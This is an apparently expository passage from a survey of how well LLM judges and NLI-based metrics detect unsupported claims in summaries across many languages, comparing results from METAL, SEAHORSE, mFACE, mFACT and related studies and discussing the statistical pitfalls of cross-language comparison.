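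| Method and model | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPTScore, Aya Expanse (8 billion) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Rating, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rating, Aya Expanse (8 billion) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

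Neither GPTScore nor asking for ratings is better in general. Llama does best with GPTScore and is useless at giving ratings, while Aya does better with ratings in every language. Casola and colleagues attribute Llama's failure to a limited ability to follow instructions. They list the base version, which lacks the instruction training their larger Llama model had, so its failure is weak evidence that small models are bad judges.

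Averages over the six *SEAHORSE* questions can hide how well a judge does on attribution. In German, Llama's GPTScore has a correlation of 0.28 with attribution but an average of only 0.02 across the six questions, partly because its correlation with freedom from repetition is −0.15. Repeated text is easy to predict, so Llama probably assigns it a high likelihood and hence a high score.

COMET, a small translation metric that Casola and colleagues also tried, shows the opposite pattern. They gave it the summary and the reference summary, with an empty string in place of the source. Its average correlation over the six questions was 0.25 to 0.38, higher than that of the language models in most settings. Its correlation with attribution was only 0.11 to 0.22, which is unsurprising because the score was computed without the article.

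The main experiment tried to improve these scores without retraining. Earlier research suggests that multilingual models use English internally as a go-between for other languages, and that they do worse in languages whose internal representations line up poorly with English. Casola and colleagues changed those representations directly:

1. They ran 500 translated sentence pairs through the model and averaged its activations, the internal numbers at a given layer, for each language.
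2. They subtracted the average for the other language from the average for English, which gives a vector $v = \bar{h}_{\text{English}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$.
3. While the model scored a summary, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations at one layer: $h' = h + \sigma v$.

They chose the layer and the strength $\sigma$ on validation data, using the average correlation over all six questions. A positive $\sigma$ moves the activations towards English and a negative one moves them away. For GPTScore with English prompts, nine of the ten chosen strengths were negative, which doesn't fit the idea that a judge works better the closer its activations are to English.

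Steering improved correlations on attribution only slightly for the language models. The largest gain was in Spanish, where a single vector averaged over the five languages, with a fixed strength of −2.5, raised the correlation for Llama's GPTScore from 0.368 to 0.388. The same vector raised the correlation for Aya's GPTScore by about 0.01 in each language but lowered Llama's in German from 0.279 to 0.272. Vectors made for each language changed the correlations for Aya's ratings by 0.003 at most. Switching Aya from GPTScore to ratings made much more difference, raising the Spanish correlation by 0.24. COMET gained more from steering than the language models did, up to 0.06 in German, but its correlations fell in Russian and Turkish.

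### Verdicts and reasons in ten languages

Language models looked like better judges in earlier results from METAL. Hada and colleagues had GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 label hallucinations in METAL's summaries, and compared the labels with the annotators' majority vote. The table gives the models' F1 scores when they had detailed instructions, averaged over the two labels and weighted by how common each is. A judge that always answered "no hallucination" would score about 0.6 on the whole collection.

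| Language | Annotators with each other | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Bengali | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| English | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Hindi | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Japanese | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Russian | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
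| Swahili | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

GPT-4's lead over the annotators in Arabic and Turkish doesn't show that it judged better, because GPT-4 was compared with the annotators' majority vote, while the annotators were compared with each other. A majority vote is easier to match than a single person because it has fewer stray errors. The clearest failure was in Bengali, where both of the better judges scored far below the annotators. GPT-4 had also written all the summaries, and Hada and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to rate their own output more highly.

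GPT-3.5's scores near zero are too low to be explained by poor judgement alone. With only two labels, a score of 0.01 means that almost every answer was wrong, so reversing the answers would make almost all of them right. The model may have treated "1", which meant that a hallucination was present, as a good score. Shorter instructions raised its Bengali score to 0.27 and its English score from 0.42 to 0.81, so the wording of a prompt can affect scores more than the language does.

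Hada and colleagues also read the reasons the judges gave for their scores. PaLM 2 marked down a Chinese summary for adding nothing new to the article, although a consistent summary should add nothing new. It gave an Arabic summary full marks for language but wrote that the text lacked a natural rhythm. Such reasons are a poor guide to why a judge gave its score, so they could mislead a user who reads them to check it.

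The human annotators also made mistakes. A Hindi summary reported that a president had praised an incident he had in fact condemned. All three annotators gave it the top mark for task quality, even though one noted the error, while GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave it the lowest. Hada and colleagues chose these examples, mostly from cases where judges and people disagreed, and don't report how often the reasons were wrong. The examples concern criteria other than the hallucination label.

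### The same documents in English and Chinese

METAL uses different articles for each language, so differences between languages are hard to interpret. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 150 documents in English and Chinese, including news, medical papers, meetings and interviews. GPT-4o translated the English originals, a second model flagged doubtful sentences, and bilingual reviewers corrected them. Three annotators then checked every sentence of 2,250 model summaries to give each summary a percentage score for faithfulness.

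All four judges correlated less well with the human percentages in Chinese:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Annotators agreed better in Chinese (alpha of 0.61) than in English (0.55), so noisier labels can't explain the drop. The summaries may explain part of it. Those from mT5 had an average faithfulness of 12% in English and 25% in Chinese, while the large language models averaged 84% to 89% in English and 77% to 83% in Chinese. The wider gap in English makes a high correlation easier to get, because a judge can achieve much of it just by giving mT5's unfaithful summaries low scores. The Chinese documents are also translations, so a judge might do better or worse on articles by Chinese journalists.

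The annotators had help from a language model, which could make any judge look better. For each sentence, Llama 3.1 gave them one argument that it was faithful, one that it was not, and a provisional verdict. Annotators of an older dataset had seen only one model's opinion, and about 95% of the wrong labels that Min and colleagues examined there matched it, so they showed their own annotators both sides. The resulting labels reached a balanced accuracy of 93% against two experts. The help did not obviously favour Llama, which came last as a judge in both languages.

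### How researchers use multilingual judges

Few researchers who use judges in several languages test them this closely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, as of November 2025. About 650 papers mentioned LLM judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned several languages or languages with little data. Of those 49, 33 used a model to evaluate texts, and eight of the 33 dealt with summarisation. The keyword search will have missed some papers, but too few to explain the imbalance.

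The review found that researchers tend to trust judges too much outside English, often because studies in English had reported high agreement with people. It also criticises relying on a single judge; only one of the 33 papers combined the verdicts of several. Adding a second judge may help less than this implies, because in Gehrmann's test GPT-5 would have differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 11% of the summaries. So for a language without ratings, a few hundred judgements by native speakers would probably reveal more about a judge's errors than another model would.

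## How well the scores work in languages other than English

Most labelled data for consistency metrics is in English, so a metric for Swahili or Thai usually relies on what a model has learned from other languages. The first check is whether the metric still ranks good summaries above bad ones in the new language.

### Three routes to a new language

The simplest method is zero-shot transfer with a multilingual model such as Google's mT5, which was trained on web text in 101 languages. Developers fine-tune the model on NLI pairs in a few languages, then give it an article and a summary in another language and use the entailment score as usual. They can use one model for every language and don't have to translate anything. However, what the model learned about entailment may not transfer to other languages, especially those with little text on the web.

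Another option is to translate the article and the summary into English and score them with an English metric. Users can then choose any English metric, but they have to translate every text they score. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) reject this approach for developing summarisers, because developers would have to translate a new batch of summaries every time they checked a model during training.

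Translation can also create errors or hide them. The Turkish sentence "İstifa etti" can mean "he resigned" or "she resigned". If the article is about a woman and the translator chooses "he" for the summary, the English metric will penalise an error that the Turkish summary doesn't contain. If the translator corrects a name that the summary garbled, the metric will miss the error.

Qiu and colleagues chose to translate the training data instead. They built their metric, mFACT, in four steps:

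1. Four English metrics score the article-summary pairs in the XSum training set. Two of the metrics are meant to catch distortions and two to catch additions.
2. The researchers put the four scores on a scale from 0 to 1, average them and rank the pairs. Pairs at the top get the label "faithful" and those at the bottom "hallucinated".
3. Google Translate turns both groups into the target language.
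4. Multilingual BERT, a small model by current standards, learns to tell the two groups apart.

Developers need to translate only once per language, and the finished metric takes little compute to run. But its labels contain mistakes from both the English metrics and the translator. Qiu and colleagues checked 100 Chinese pairs labelled "faithful" and found hallucinations in 13. The English metrics had ranked nine of these wrongly, and bad translation caused the other four.

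mFACT also reads at most 512 tokens, while the average article in the six languages they studied runs from about 740 tokens in French to 1,650 in Vietnamese. A correct statement drawn from the end of a long article may therefore look invented.

### From sentence pairs to summaries

The standard test of multilingual NLI is XNLI, a set of English sentence pairs professionally translated into 14 other languages. For the mFACE project, Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-XXL on 162,000 English pairs from ANLI and 37,000 pairs from XNLI. They used XNLI's development set because its training set is machine-translated. The model only predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so "neutral" and "contradiction" count as one label.

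The model's accuracy on the XNLI test set ranges from 93.5% in English to 86.3% in Urdu and averages 90.0%. Only a third of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answered "not entailed" would score 67%, which makes these figures less impressive than they look. An earlier mT5-XXL model provides better evidence for transfer because it learned the task from English pairs alone and had to choose between all three labels, where guessing would score 33%. It scored 91.6% in English and 79.8% in Urdu.

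A model could do well on XNLI and badly on summaries for several reasons. XNLI's premises are much shorter than news articles. Its Urdu pairs are translated from English, so they contain few of the names and institutions that fill Urdu news. People wrote its false hypotheses deliberately, and these differ from the mistakes that summarisers make. Aharoni and colleagues warn that XL-Sum articles may be too different from the texts on which they had tested their model.

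Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on the same data and tested it on mFACE's human attribution ratings. The table shows their results alongside the original model's XNLI accuracy for the languages that both datasets cover.

| Language | XNLI accuracy | ROC AUC on mFACE summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 91.7% | 0.81 |
| French | 91.4% | 0.92 |
| Russian | 90.3% | 0.89 |
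| Arabic | 90.0% | 0.88 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 89.8% | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 89.1% | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 88.7% | 0.72 |
| Thai | 88.0% | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 87.2% | 0.88 |
| Urdu | 86.3% | 0.69 |

The two columns correlate at about 0.35, but only 0.03 without Urdu. Each ROC AUC comes from only 70 summaries and could easily be off by 0.10, so the table doesn't show that the model really works better in Swahili than in English. The noise could also be hiding a stronger correlation. Still, a developer going by XNLI accuracy would have expected the metric to work best in English, which came ninth.

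### Attribution ratings in 45 languages

*SEAHORSE* offers the most informative comparison. It tests several metrics on the mFACE attribution ratings, once for the five languages that the two datasets share (English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and once for all 45 mFACE languages.

| Metric | Correlation, 5 languages | ROC AUC, 5 languages | Correlation, all 45 | ROC AUC, all 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
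| ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| mT5-XXL trained on XNLI | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| mT5-XXL trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| mT5-XXL trained on mFACE ratings | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

In the five shared languages, the NLI model and the *SEAHORSE* metric are about equally good. The NLI model has the higher ROC AUC but the lower correlation. If the developers used only the tenth of mFACE that Aharoni and colleagues had reserved for testing, these figures are based on about 350 summaries, too few to distinguish 0.79 from 0.82. Across all 45 languages, the NLI model is clearly worse, while the *SEAHORSE* metric scores no lower than it did in the five, although its training ratings covered only six languages, compared with 15 in XNLI.

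The metric trained on mFACE ratings from all 45 languages did no better on attribution than the *SEAHORSE* metric. So a developer who wants an attribution metric for a new language may gain little from training on a few hundred ratings in that language, but would still need them to test the metric.

This doesn't hold for every question about a summary. The developers used the *SEAHORSE* metric for conciseness to predict mFACE's "informativeness" rating (whether a summary is good overall). Its ROC AUC fell from 0.81 in the five languages to 0.74 in all 45, while the metric trained on mFACE stayed at about 0.80. The conciseness and informativeness questions are worded differently, but this is also true in the five languages, so wording alone doesn't explain the fall.

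### Why the NLI model falls behind

One possible cause is the way the statistic was calculated. If the developers pooled summaries from all 45 languages, a metric that generally gives higher scores in some languages than in others would appear less accurate, even if it ranked summaries well within each language. The results from Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this effect is small. Their NLI model's average ROC AUC across the 45 languages is 0.733 when calculated separately for each language and 0.716 when calculated per example, which presumably pools the languages. The within-language average is 0.853 for the five languages shared with *SEAHORSE*, compared with 0.733 for all 45, so most of the fall happens within languages.

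Poor knowledge of the smaller languages can't fully explain the drop, because both metrics start from mT5-XXL and only one metric's results drop. Careless human ratings in some languages can't fully explain it either, because they would lower the results of both.

The metrics do differ in the text they were trained on. The *SEAHORSE* metric was trained on whole articles, many of them from the BBC, and on summaries that included the output of mT5 models. mFACE consists of the same kind of material, so it tested the metric on new languages but not on a new kind of text. For the NLI model, both were new. It performed well enough on the new kind of text in five widely used languages, but perhaps not in languages it had learned less well.

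The choice of summaries may also have put the NLI model at a disadvantage. Five of mFACE's six sets of model summaries came from systems that Aharoni and colleagues had built using a similar NLI model, either to filter or label the training data or to choose the final version of the system. Summaries produced this way are more likely to contain errors that an NLI model misses. From the plain summariser to the best filtered one, the average NLI score rose from 64 to 76.5 out of 100, while the share of summaries that people found attributable rose from 44% to 52%. But this applies in all 45 languages, so it explains a low NLI score overall better than it explains the fall from five languages to 45.

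### Adding machine-labelled summaries

If the kind of training text matters, adding article-summary pairs to the NLI data should help even in languages that those pairs don't cover. Gekhman and colleagues tested this. They trained mT5-XXL on XL-Sum to write summaries, used it to summarise WikiLingua guides in English, French, Spanish and German, and used FLAN-PaLM to label the summaries. They then added 100,000 labelled summaries to ANLI and XNLI, either all in English or split equally between the four languages.

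The table groups mFACE's 45 test sets by whether XNLI includes the language and gives the average ROC AUC.

| Training data | 13 sets, language in XNLI | 32 sets, language not in XNLI | All 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI and XNLI | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.733 |
| The same and 100,000 English summaries | 0.835 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| The same and 100,000 summaries in four languages | 0.864 | 0.735 | 0.772 |

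The English summaries made no difference on average in the languages that XNLI covers, but they helped in the others. This is consistent with the NLI model performing worst when the language and the kind of text are both unfamiliar. Using four languages instead of one improved results in both groups, but the gap between them barely narrowed.

The version with four languages beat the NLI model in 35 of the 45 sets. If the additional data made no difference, this many improvements would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 times. Results for single languages are much less reliable. For example, the result for Igbo rose from 0.62 to 0.76 and the result for Russian fell from 0.89 to 0.81, but each is based on only 70 summaries.

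Whether a language has NLI data doesn't fully explain how well the scores work in it. The original NLI model reached 0.98 in Japanese, 0.90 in Bengali and 0.87 in Korean, although XNLI has no pairs in these languages. (In METAL, which used different summaries, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did worst as judges in Bengali.) The same NLI model scored only 0.44 in Persian and 0.40 in Serbian written in Latin script, but 0.84 in Serbian written in Cyrillic.

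A model that didn't understand a language at all should score around 0.5, so results below that suggest a problem with the test. The additional training data raised these two scores only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.44. An unlucky sample or unreliable ratings could explain the low scores. Lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation for Persian, which has plenty of text on the web.

### What mFACT's validation shows

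Qiu and colleagues tested mFACT in Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They compared it with a multilingual BERT model trained on XNLI and with a version of mFACT trained on the untranslated English pairs. In the table, precision is the share of pairs the classifier accepted as faithful that were labelled faithful, and recall is the share of pairs labelled faithful that the classifier accepted. The last column gives the correlation with human preferences.

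| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on XNLI | 52.9% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 0.22 |
| mFACT, untranslated training data | 64.2% | 98.9% | 28.3% | 0.44 |
| mFACT | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 0.45 |

The accuracy of 95.3% is weak evidence that the classifier can judge consistency. The test labels come from the same four English metrics as the training labels, so the classifier scores well by reproducing what it learned from those metrics, including their errors. The test pairs also come only from the two ends of the ranking, which excludes all the difficult cases in the middle.

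Human preferences are a fairer test. For nine articles in each language, three native speakers chose the more faithful of two summaries. The untranslated version of mFACT agreed with their choices about as often as the translated one, despite its much lower accuracy. This is probably because its scores in other languages still tended to rank better summaries higher, even though most were too low to pass the threshold and it rejected nearly three quarters of the "faithful" pairs. Translating the training data may therefore have improved classification at the threshold more than ranking.

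With only 54 articles in total, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.64 when the measured value is 0.45, and the lead over the XNLI model is also uncertain.

Qiu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that NLI and judging faithfulness are only loosely related, because their NLI model was small and had to compare whole articles with whole summaries. Laban and colleagues had found that comparing whole texts barely beats guessing, even in English, when a model is trained only on MNLI pairs. The much larger NLI model in the mFACE comparison had a ROC AUC of 0.82 in five languages, so it clearly captured much of what raters mean by attribution.

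In a further experiment, they trained summarisers on other languages, giving more weight to training examples that a metric rated as faithful, and then had the summarisers write in English. Weighting by mFACT gave more faithful English summaries than no weighting. But it scored less than one point out of 100 higher than weighting by the XNLI model on each of the four English metrics used to measure faithfulness, and those same metrics had been used to train mFACT.

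### Biographies in 19 languages

Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, judged learned metrics less favourably. They asked BLOOMZ-mt, an open multilingual model, for biographies of 500 people in 19 languages and compared the output with each person's Wikipedia page in the same language. The model wrote without access to the page, so the task isn't summarisation. Their main metric uses the SummaC-ZS formula with a multilingual NLI model, scoring each sentence of the biography against the sentence on the page that best supports it.

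The researchers had human labels only in English and Chinese. One of them checked about 100 passages and about 100 single facts in each language. The table gives the correlation between each metric and the share of facts that the page supports.

| Metric | Passages, both languages | Single facts, both languages | Passages, English | Single facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI entailment score | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
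| mFACT | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| *SEAHORSE* metric (mT5-Large) | −0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The *SEAHORSE* metric's poor result is more likely due to the length of the source than to the metric's lack of Chinese training data, which is the cause Kang and colleagues give. The metric also did badly in English, for which it had the most training data, and the larger version did well across mFACE's 45 languages. A full Wikipedia page is often much longer than a news article. The NLI metric can search the page sentence by sentence, while the learned metrics have to process as much of it as they can at once.

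The NLI metric was worse at finding claims that the page neither supports nor contradicts. A score designed to find them correlated at 0.28 with the share of such claims in a passage. mFACT did about equally well, at −0.29, where the correlation is negative because a higher mFACT score means more support.

Their best-known claim is that NLI metrics fail in languages with few resources. They had no human labels in those languages, so they checked whether two NLI scores agreed. One score compares a model-written biography with the person's Wikipedia page, and the other compares it with four more biographies of that person by the same model. The second score is meant to detect invented details, which tend to change from one attempt to the next. The two scores correlated at 0.55 in English, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.52 in French, but only 0.09 in Finnish, 0.05 in Korean and 0.00 in Romanian.

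Very short texts are a simpler explanation for the low agreement than an NLI model that works poorly in Finnish. BLOOMZ-mt produced an average of 1.7 tokens per biography in Finnish and 2.0 in Korean, compared with 78 in English. In seven of the 19 languages, fewer than 100 biographies were in the right language. An NLI model has almost nothing to compare in texts this short, however well it handles the language.

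High agreement wouldn't be strong evidence either, since both scores come from the same NLI model and can share its mistakes. Where human ratings exist, they partly contradict the claim. In Gekhman and colleagues' test, a larger NLI model reached a ROC AUC of 0.87 in Korean but only 0.56 in Ukrainian. Kang and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that BLOOMZ-mt fails in many languages, but it doesn't show whether the metrics fail too.

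### Human ratings in more languages

Many of the more recent collections of ratings cover qualities other than consistency, so they don't always help in testing these metrics. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, gathered about 20,000 ratings in Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Yoruba. Raters judged whether summaries by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were coherent and complete, but not whether the article supported them. To get a wider spread of scores, the researchers damaged a third of the summaries. In some, they replaced names with other names from the article. This usually makes a summary inconsistent, but they counted it as damage to completeness. If they still have the undamaged versions, comparing each with its name-swapped version could be a simple test of consistency metrics in all eight languages, without any new ratings.

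They also calculated that a study needs about 400 summaries per language to detect a significant correlation between a metric and human ratings, though the number depends on the size of the effect. With 70 summaries, researchers can be fairly sure that a correlation of 0.4 isn't zero, but they can't tell whether a metric at 0.4 is better than one at 0.3. mFACE has 700 rated summaries per language, which is enough for most purposes, but researchers who train on nine tenths of them have only 70 left for testing. Metrics that weren't trained on mFACE could be tested on all 700.

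Forde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, asked people to compare pairs of summaries in English, Chinese and Indonesian. They found that standard metrics, including language-model judges, were unreliable in English and more so in the other two languages. The study was a small pilot and looked at overall summary quality, so it supports caution about multilingual metrics but does not show how well any of them detects unsupported claims.

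Some researchers still check consistency only in English. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026) generated English and Hindi summaries of Indian court judgments. They checked the English summaries with SummaC-Conv and by testing whether every name in the summary also appears in the judgment. For the Hindi summaries they list only ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a summary with a reference instead of the source. Multilingual NLI models cover Hindi, but a metric would have to compare each Hindi summary with an English judgment. Good results on mFACE don't guarantee that this works, because its articles and summaries are always in the same language.

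## Whether a score means the same thing in two languages

Saying that a metric "works" in both German and Turkish can mean any of three things:

- Within each language, consistent summaries tend to score higher than inconsistent ones.
- One threshold has the same effect in every language, so it passes the same share of consistent summaries and the same share of inconsistent ones.
- Languages with higher average scores really have more consistent summaries.

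ROC AUC tests only the ranking within a language. Suppose a metric scores eight German summaries, and then gives eight equally good Turkish summaries the same scores minus 0.2:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 |

In both languages, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so ROC AUC is 0.94. But five German summaries score above 0.5, compared with three Turkish ones. Counting the rest as hallucinated would give a rate of 38% for German and 63% for Turkish, when the true rate is 50% in both. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because each language has one misclassified summary, an inconsistent one that scores above the threshold in German and a consistent one that doesn't in Turkish.

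### Entailment and human ratings in 45 languages

For the mFACE project, Aharoni and colleagues published both NLI results and human ratings for each language, so the two can be compared. The table covers the human-written references and the project's plain summariser, an mT5-XXL model trained on all of XL-Sum, in the version with the best ROUGE score. "Entailed" is the share of summaries that the NLI model classifies as entailed by the article, and "accepted" is the share of "yes" answers from human raters on attribution.

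| Language | Model summaries entailed | Model summaries accepted | Training references entailed | Test references accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 76.8% | 11% | 69.0% | 7% |
| Persian | 71.7% | 26% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Bengali | 71.1% | 79% | 48.6% | 61% |
| English | 68.3% | 38% | 60.0% | 30% |
| Marathi | 61.8% | 61% | 29.3% | 52% |
| Arabic | 55.2% | 20% | 45.2% | 14% |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 42% | 35.3% | 35% |

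Japanese summaries rank as the most consistent of all 45 languages when scored by the NLI model, but last when rated by people. For model summaries, the correlation between NLI scores and human ratings across languages is only 0.16, or 0.33 without Japanese. With so few languages, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to 0.43. For reference summaries, the correlation is −0.28, or −0.15 without Japanese, but the NLI scores and human ratings come from different articles.

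The human figures cover 100 articles per language, while the NLI figures cover the whole test set. Sampling error on 100 articles is about five percentage points, and the human figures for model summaries have a standard deviation of 12 points across languages. Sampling error therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variance between languages.

If the raters' answers are the standard, the NLI model's threshold also works differently in Japanese and Arabic. In Japanese, raters accept 11% of summaries. Even if all of these pass, the other 65.8 points of the pass rate must come from the 89% that raters reject, so at least 74% of rejected summaries pass. In Arabic, at most 55% of rejected summaries pass, assuming they pass no more often than accepted ones.

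Yet the scores seem to rank Japanese summaries very well. In Gekhman and colleagues' test, an NLI model trained on the same data had a ROC AUC of 0.98 in Japanese. That test had only 70 summaries, of which raters had probably accepted about ten, but it suggests that the disagreement comes mostly from the threshold for counting a summary as consistent. A much higher threshold might match the Japanese raters' judgements well.

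### Metric, raters or articles?

The NLI model's scores may be too high in Japanese. Its training data included no Japanese NLI pairs, so nothing in that data determined how high its Japanese scores should be. But a lack of NLI pairs doesn't always inflate scores. Marathi has none either, and there the model and the raters give almost the same figure for model-written summaries.

Raters in different languages may also apply different standards. Each language had a small group of raters (of the 388 in total, seven lived in Japan and six in Saudi Arabia), so one or two unusually strict people could noticeably lower a language's figure. Across languages, the share of model summaries that raters accept correlates at 0.79 with the share of reference summaries they accept. Differences in strictness between the groups would produce this correlation, since the same people rated both.

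But differences between articles would also produce it. If the BBC's Japanese openings often contain facts that are missing from the rest of the article, the references will fail, and a summariser trained on them will learn to add unsupported facts. The NLI model should then label few Japanese references as entailed, but it labels more as entailed than in any other language. This counts against the explanation only if the model is reliable in Japanese, which is in dispute.

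*SEAHORSE* helps with the question of raters because it has ratings for summaries of BBC articles from the same collection, in five of the same languages. Both projects used the same definition of attribution and rated summaries from a fine-tuned mT5-XXL model. The table gives the share of summaries that raters accepted.

| Language | References, *SEAHORSE* | References, mFACE | mT5-XXL, *SEAHORSE* | mT5-XXL, mFACE |
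|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 30% | 62% | 38% |
| Russian | 48% | 28% | 44% | 36% |
| Turkish | 46% | 47% | 54% | 52% |
| Vietnamese | 37% | 21% | 38% | 44% |
| Spanish | 31% | 35% | 39% | 42% |

For reference summaries, English falls from first place in *SEAHORSE* to third in mFACE, and its figure halves, while Spanish rises from last place to second. Both projects drew their articles at random, so the articles are very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. The gap more likely reflects the raters or how each project trained them.

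Groups of raters can therefore differ by as much as most pairs of languages do in mFACE. This doesn't show how much of the Japanese gap is due to the raters, because only one group rated Japanese.

The underlying problem is that articles, summaries, raters and possibly the metric's behaviour all change together from one language to the next. More summaries per language would reduce sampling error but wouldn't separate these causes. Other designs keep some of them fixed:

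| Design | What can still differ between languages |
|---|---|
| Different articles and raters in each language, as in mFACE | articles, summaries, raters, metric |
| A metric scores translations of the same articles and summaries | metric, translation |
| People rate translations of the same articles and summaries | raters, translation |
| Every group of raters also rates one shared set in English | raters |

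### What the SEAHORSE ratings show

*SEAHORSE* has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. These are the shares of "yes" answers to the attribution question, over all summarisers:

| Language | All summaries | How-to guides | BBC articles (XL-Sum) | Newspaper articles (MLSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66% | 53% | | 79% |
| English | 53% | 58% | 57% | |
| Spanish | 52% | 55% | 39% | 63% |
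| Russian | 50% | 53% | 48% | |
| Turkish | 47% | 44% | 48% | |
| Vietnamese | 43% | 49% | 37% | |

German is far ahead overall, but only because half of its summaries are of newspaper articles. On how-to guides, it falls behind English and Spanish. English also includes XSum, where raters accepted only 42% of summaries, compared with 57% for XL-Sum. Both collections consist of BBC articles in English, so changing the collection, and the summarisers trained on it, can change the acceptance rate by 15 points even when the language stays the same.

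The order of the languages also depends on where the summaries came from. On how-to guides, German has the highest rate of the six languages for references (65%) but the lowest for PaLM when it was given one example (63%). Spanish is joint last for references (50%) and first for PaLM (85%). So the table doesn't support a general claim that German summaries are more faithful than Vietnamese ones. The rates imply an alpha for rater agreement of about 0.58 in German and 0.35 in Vietnamese, so the large share of "yes" answers doesn't explain why German raters agreed more.

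These rates also affect what a passing score means. Suppose a threshold passes 80% of consistent summaries and 20% of inconsistent ones in every language. If 66% of summaries are consistent, as in German, the chance that a passing summary is consistent is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.66}{0.8 \times 0.66 + 0.2 \times 0.34} \approx 0.89$$

At the Vietnamese rate of 43%, it is 0.75. A user who wants equal reliability in both languages would need a stricter threshold in Vietnamese, even though the metric behaves the same way in both.

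### Judging the same content in several languages

Parallel texts remove the differences between articles. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five language models the same content in different languages, including 142 WikiLingua summaries in 18 languages. A judge that depends only on content should give the same verdict on every version. Fu and Liu measured this consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater.

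| Judge | WikiLingua summaries accepted | Kappa across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters) | 90% | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 68% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 60% | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 0.17 |

Like alpha, kappa can be low for a judge that accepts nearly everything, even if its verdicts rarely change. For yes/no verdicts, the share of disagreement between two languages is

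$$(1-\kappa) \times 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of summaries accepted. This gives 21% for GPT-4o and 12% for Aya, so Aya changed its verdict less often despite its lower kappa. Either figure is large enough to matter when someone compares languages whose true rates differ by only a few points.

Fu and Liu treat the share of summaries a judge accepts as its accuracy, because all the summaries were references, which they assumed to be correct. But *SEAHORSE* raters found only 50% to 65% of WikiLingua references attributable, depending on the language. If the judges were checking whether the source supported each summary, GPT-4o's 66% may be closer to the truth than Aya's 90%. The prompts covered correctness more generally, so this comparison is only rough.

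A judge can give inconsistent verdicts across languages without favouring any of them. It could accept 60 out of 100 summaries in both German and Thai, but a different 60 in each. Its verdicts on single summaries would then be unreliable, but its averages would still be comparable. To detect a bias, researchers need the acceptance rate in each language on the same texts, as well as kappa.

More recent results suggest that the problem has shrunk for some tasks but not disappeared. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts on exam answers in English with their verdicts on the same answers in 22 other languages. Agreement declined in low-resource languages, but not in all of them. In Albanian it was still 96.8%. Checking an exam answer is a different task from checking a summary against a long article, so these figures may not apply to summaries.

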